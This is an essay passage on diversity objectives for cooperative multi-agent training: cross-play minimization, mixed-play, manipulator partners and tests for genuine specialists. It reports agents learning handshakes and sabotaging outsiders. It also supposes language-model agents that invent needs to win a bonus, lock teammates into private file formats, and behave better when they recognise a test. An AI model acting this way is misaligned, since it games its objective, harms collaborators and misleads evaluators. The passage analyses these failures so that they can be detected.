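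Comparing the partners' actions is unreliable, because it also counts differences that don't matter. Two teams of cooks may divide the work identically but walk different routes round the kitchen. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) gives an example from a game about reaching certain points together. An older method produced teammates that differed only superficially, while a better set included teammates heading for each rewarded point.

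*Cross-play minimization* uses the task reward to tell teams apart. Researchers pair a player from one team with a player from another, which is called cross-play, and treat a low reward as a sign that the teams have different strategies. Let *U*(*i*, *j*) be the reward when a player from team *i* works with a player from team *j*. With *m* teams, a common form of the objective is

Σᵢ [*U*(*i*, *i*) − (*λ*/(*m* − 1)) Σⱼ *U*(*i*, *j*)], where *j* runs over the other teams

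Each team's reward rises when it does well on its own and falls when it does well with outsiders. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul found in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (2023) that this approach discovered more solutions than other methods in several games with more than one goal. Sarkar and colleagues show why, using a game where neither player sees the other's moves. Many compatible strategies lead to one prize, and a single strategy leads to another. Methods that compare actions typically found several routes to the first prize, but a team penalized for doing well with outsiders consistently found the second.

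### Handshakes and sabotage

The objective rewards agents for failing with outsiders, whatever the cause. Two teams may fail together because their strategies are incompatible, but agents can also learn to recognise outsiders and stop cooperating with them.

In one example from Sarkar and colleagues, a cook puts a plate in an odd place. A teammate picks it up, but an outsider ignores it, which prompts the cook to ruin the game. Such a signal is called a *handshake*. It hurts the team very little because its own members always respond correctly and so avoid the sabotage. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Agents paired with outsiders deliberately played cards that the rules made useless.

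*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem to a one-move game. One player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose one team plays A and C while another plays B and E. Each team scores 1 on its own and 0 in cross-play, so the objective is 2. If the first team switches from C to D, its own score falls to 0.9, but one of the two mixed pairs now scores −1. With *λ* at 0.25, the value Lauffer and colleagues used in their experiments, the objective rises to 1.9 + 0.25 = 2.15. The diversity term therefore makes D the better choice, even though D is worse than C whatever the other player does.

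In a small Overcooked kitchen, two teams trained with cross-play minimization each earned 240 on their own but only 1.25 when mixed. The mixed score was low because the cooks stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish. When Lauffer and colleagues prevented sabotage, teams earned 240 whether mixed or not. They concluded that this kitchen contains very little genuine diversity, so almost all of the apparent difference in strategy was sabotage.

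Agents can also get a low cross-play reward without any sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues trained a partner to expose weaknesses in a cook that had learned by self-play and always walked clockwise. The partner walked anticlockwise, which is sensible, but the reward fell from 240 to 4.6 because each agent waited for the other to move aside. The reward alone can't distinguish this from sabotage, so an engineer has to watch what agents do with outsiders.

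### Attempts to prevent sabotage

Sarkar and colleagues tried to stop agents from knowing when sabotage would be rewarded. In their *mixed-play*, a game starts with a random mixture of moves from play within the team and from cross-play, then switches without notice to play within the team only. An agent whose handshake has just failed may therefore still need to cooperate.

The test used a game in which two players stand on a line of five places and score by landing on the same place. Both must move every turn, and stepping off the line ends the game with a heavy penalty. The table shows how a second team behaved at different mixed-play weights.

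| Weight | Own score (best is 2) | Score with the first team | Mixed games with a step off the line | Mixed games with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, the second team looks most different from the first, but only because its players sometimes jump off the line. With a mixed-play weight of 1, the second team often plays exactly as the first does. A weight of 0.5 gives the best result, and the team it produces has a higher cross-play score than the one trained without mixed-play.

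The researchers then trained an agent on eight Overcooked conventions and paired it with 25 people. It averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for an agent whose training partners had learned without mixed-play and 3.25 for an expert human partner. However, three of the eight conventions widened the range of the training set but hardly ever matched how these people played.

In the small kitchen that Lauffer and colleagues studied, mixed-play didn't prevent the sabotage. Teams trained with it scored 220 on their own and 2 when mixed. Hiding the partner's identity may not be enough, because in the one-move game D raises the objective even though agents have nothing to observe before choosing. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) proposes an alternative to mixed-play that takes less computation, in which agents practise simulated games that start from positions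 reached in cross-play. This method probably has the same weakness, since a one-move game has only one starting position.

Lauffer and colleagues instead require every agent's behaviour to be the best response to at least one possible partner. D can't meet this requirement, because C scores higher than D with both A and B. To enforce the requirement, they give each agent a training partner called a *manipulator*. The agent learns only to score well with its manipulator, while the manipulator adjusts its play to steer the agent towards a strategy unlike the other agents' strategies. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

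In a game where two players score by collecting coins of the same colour, the method produced one team that preferred red and another that preferred green. When players from different teams met, they began with different colours, noticed the mismatch and gathered a matching coin. These agents have different habits but can still work with outsiders, as specialists in a cooperative society should. The method takes about three times as long as ordinary cross-play minimization, and the researchers have no proof that it always ends in rational strategies.

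### Diverse, specialised and overfit

Sabotage also makes agents less useful as training partners. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, a study presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, examined which partners produce a *generalist* that works well with strangers. They used a version of Overcooked with several recipes and measured three properties of a population of partners:

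- *Diversity* is the entropy of the recipes that the whole population completes.
- *Specialization* is minus the average entropy of the recipes that each pair of partners completes.
- *Overfitness* is one minus the partners' success rate with an "oracle" generalist, which serves as the standard for good cooperation.

Suppose there are six recipes and six pairs of cooks, and each pair makes only one recipe, which no other pair makes. Their diversity is 2.58 bits, and their specialization is 0, its highest possible value. If every pair instead makes all six recipes equally often, diversity is still 2.58 bits but specialization falls to −2.58. The sum of diversity and specialization is the mutual information between pair and recipe, which is 2.58 bits for the specialists and 0 for the versatile pairs. Some diversity rewards use this quantity to make agents distinguishable.

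Generalists were less robust when their training partners were unspecialized or overfit. *Diversity Is Not All You Need* found that cross-play minimization produced diverse and specialized but overfit partners. Adding mixed-play reduced the overfitting but could make the partners somewhat less specialized.

The remedy, *SpecTRL*, passes the specialties on to new partners. Each new partner trains with an old one and tries only to earn the task reward. It therefore has a reason to nudge the old partner towards cooperating, so it can pick up the specialty without the sabotage. In a second version, the new partner also learns directly from the old one's policy. This kept the population diverse and removed the overfitting. Generalists that trained with the new partners were more robust than those that trained with the old ones.

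These specialists are used to train a good generalist, and an engineer could delete them afterwards, so the study's advice to use them is not evidence that a finished society should contain specialists. Other training methods may also work. *CooT* (2025) trains agents to adapt to a partner from their recent history together, with less emphasis on diversifying the partners, though it still learns from varied pairs. The specialist study's measures are useful more widely because they check whether each agent keeps to its own work, but they depend on someone deciding that recipes matter and routes round the kitchen don't.

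### Other false gains

A diversity term can fail even if no agent sabotages another. The table lists the main failures and how an engineer might notice them.

| Failure | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| differences that affect no outcome | cooks take different routes | swapping the agents changes nothing |
| incompetent agents kept for their rarity | a librarian that invents papers | the agent fails at its own kind of work |
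| needs invented to employ a specialist | a literature search for a problem that needs only a calculation | nobody uses the result, and requests stop when the bonus is switched off |
| harmful specialists counted as a gain | an expert in forgery | removing the agent makes people better off, though diversity falls |

Invented needs are the hardest to notice because they make an agent look useful. A coordinator that earns a bonus for diversity may keep ordering unneeded work from a rare specialist. A programmer could also store its files in a format that no other agent can read, so that every later project depends on the programmer. Removing the programmer would then sharply reduce output, even though the society never needed the format.

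To catch harmful specialists, the designer needs a separate check on how the society's work affects other people. An agent that writes convincing forgeries may be highly competent and unlike all the others, so a minimum standard of skill won't exclude it. The designer has to leave harmful abilities out of the diversity score from the start.

*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) argues that existing diversity measures are heuristics that may not improve cooperation in general. It proposes finding the set of best responses to all possible teammates instead. On this approach, training with two teammates that call for the same response is no better than training with one. It therefore ignores differences in the cooks' routes, but it would also ignore differences between two specialists whom a coordinator should treat identically. This makes it better suited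 to training than to valuing diversity as an end.

### Six tests in order

Suppose society V's three kinds of agent are provers, who contribute 10 units of work each, programmers, who contribute 9, and librarians, who contribute 8. An agent that does another kind's work contributes only 2. The table shows V's score under two rules. The first adds up all the work. The second assumes that every project needs equal amounts of proof, programming and literature search, so it counts only complete sets, and the score is three times the smallest of the three totals. Agents switch to another kind's work when this raises the score, unless a test fixes their jobs.

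| Change to V | Total work | Complete sets |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54 | 48 |
| remove one librarian | 46 | 30 |
| swap the jobs of a prover and a librarian | 40 | 30 |
| replace one librarian with a copy of a prover | 56 | 30 |
| use six copies of a prover (society H) | 60 | 12 |

An engineer can start by removing one agent and measuring how much the society's performance drops. If there are two librarians and each project needs only one, removing one may not lower performance, so the engineer should also remove all agents of that kind. The remaining agents need time to adjust before the final measurement. Otherwise, a removed agent would seem more valuable than it is if its teammates had learned to stop cooperating when a familiar agent disappears, or if they depended on its private file format.

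The next test is to swap two agents' roles. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that if swapping two agents' behaviour doesn't change the reward, their differences are probably irrelevant to the task. In V, the swap reduces total work by 14 units, so the prover and the librarian have different skills. If the six agents were relabelled copies of one another, the swap would not reduce total work. With language-model agents, the engineer should exchange the assignments but leave each agent's instructions and tools in place, because moving those too would turn each agent into the other kind of specialist.

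The next test replaces an agent with a copy of another. Removing an agent also removes a worker, but replacing it keeps the society the same size. Under the plain sum, V loses 8 units when a librarian leaves but gains 2 when a prover takes its place. *PopGen* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for training partners. It first filled eight places with copies of one agent, then used more distinct agents with fewer copies of each. Performance with new partners rose by 34% with the addition of the fourth distinct agent. The number of places stayed at eight, so extra partners can't explain the gain.

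The next test compares the whole society with copies of its best agent at equal compute. The budget should include the compute used by agents that route and coordinate work, and the copies should be free to communicate and divide the work among themselves. To avoid favouring a lucky agent, the engineer should use separate tasks to choose the best one. A majority vote can reject a correct answer that only one specialist gives, while a judge that picks the best answer may find it, so each society should use the method that suits it.

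The fifth step is to repeat the tests on unseen tasks and with unfamiliar partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) does this in a foraging game by moving the goals to places the agents hadn't trained on, then comparing how well the agents do with familiar and unfamiliar partners. A small difference in performance suggests that the agents don't rely on private conventions.

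An engineer can also test for sabotage by adding an option that is never useful. Lauffer and colleagues added a corner to their coin game that took 0.1 points from both players for every step either of them stood in it. Agents trained with the mixed-play method learned to incur a large penalty there when they met outsiders, while agents trained with manipulators avoided the corner. For a society of language models, the useless option could be a command that deletes a teammate's draft in a test workspace.

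Good results with simulated partners may not carry over to people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out that researchers rarely check whether cross-play rankings predict how well agents work with humans, and describes a planned study with 100 participants to test this. If the society will work alongside people, the tests should include people among the unfamiliar partners.

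Finally, the engineer can recompute the diversity score with a different similarity matrix. The foraging researchers also replayed recorded Overcooked games to several populations of partners, compared the actions the agents chose in the same situations, and scored each population by its two most similar members. Scoring by the closest pair exposes a near-duplicate that an average could hide, but comparing actions counts different routes round the kitchen as diversity. Cross-play ignores harmless differences in route but can count sabotage as diversity. A society that looks diverse on both measures is therefore more convincing than one that looks diverse on only one. If society V is more diverse than another society under only one matrix, the engineer should say which matrix and defend the choice.

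### Specialists that the output doesn't need

A designer can test whether agents are real specialists by removing them and swapping their roles, and whether the society's output benefits from having them by replacing them with copies. V has real specialists under both scoring rules, but its output benefits from all three kinds only under the rule that counts complete sets. Under the plain sum, only a designer who values diversity for its own sake has a reason to keep the librarians. That designer may even count an agent whose removal doesn't lower output, if it passes a direct test of skill at its own kind of work.

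None of the six tests can show whether variety is good in itself. They may also miss a use for variety that appears only when conditions change. Agents that can recognise a test might behave better during it, just as agents in cross-play learned to recognise outsiders.

Because the end claim allows a designer to keep an agent that adds no output, it could excuse almost any failed test. A designer could defend the useless librarian, or even the cooks with different routes, by saying that diversity was the goal. To prevent this, the designer should write down before training which differences are valuable, how well an agent must do its own kind of work to count, and how much output the users would give up. For the mathematics workspace, the valuable differences might include proving, programming and searching the literature, but not writing style, file formats or forgery. A skilled librarian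 would then count towards diversity even if it were idle, but not if it invented papers.
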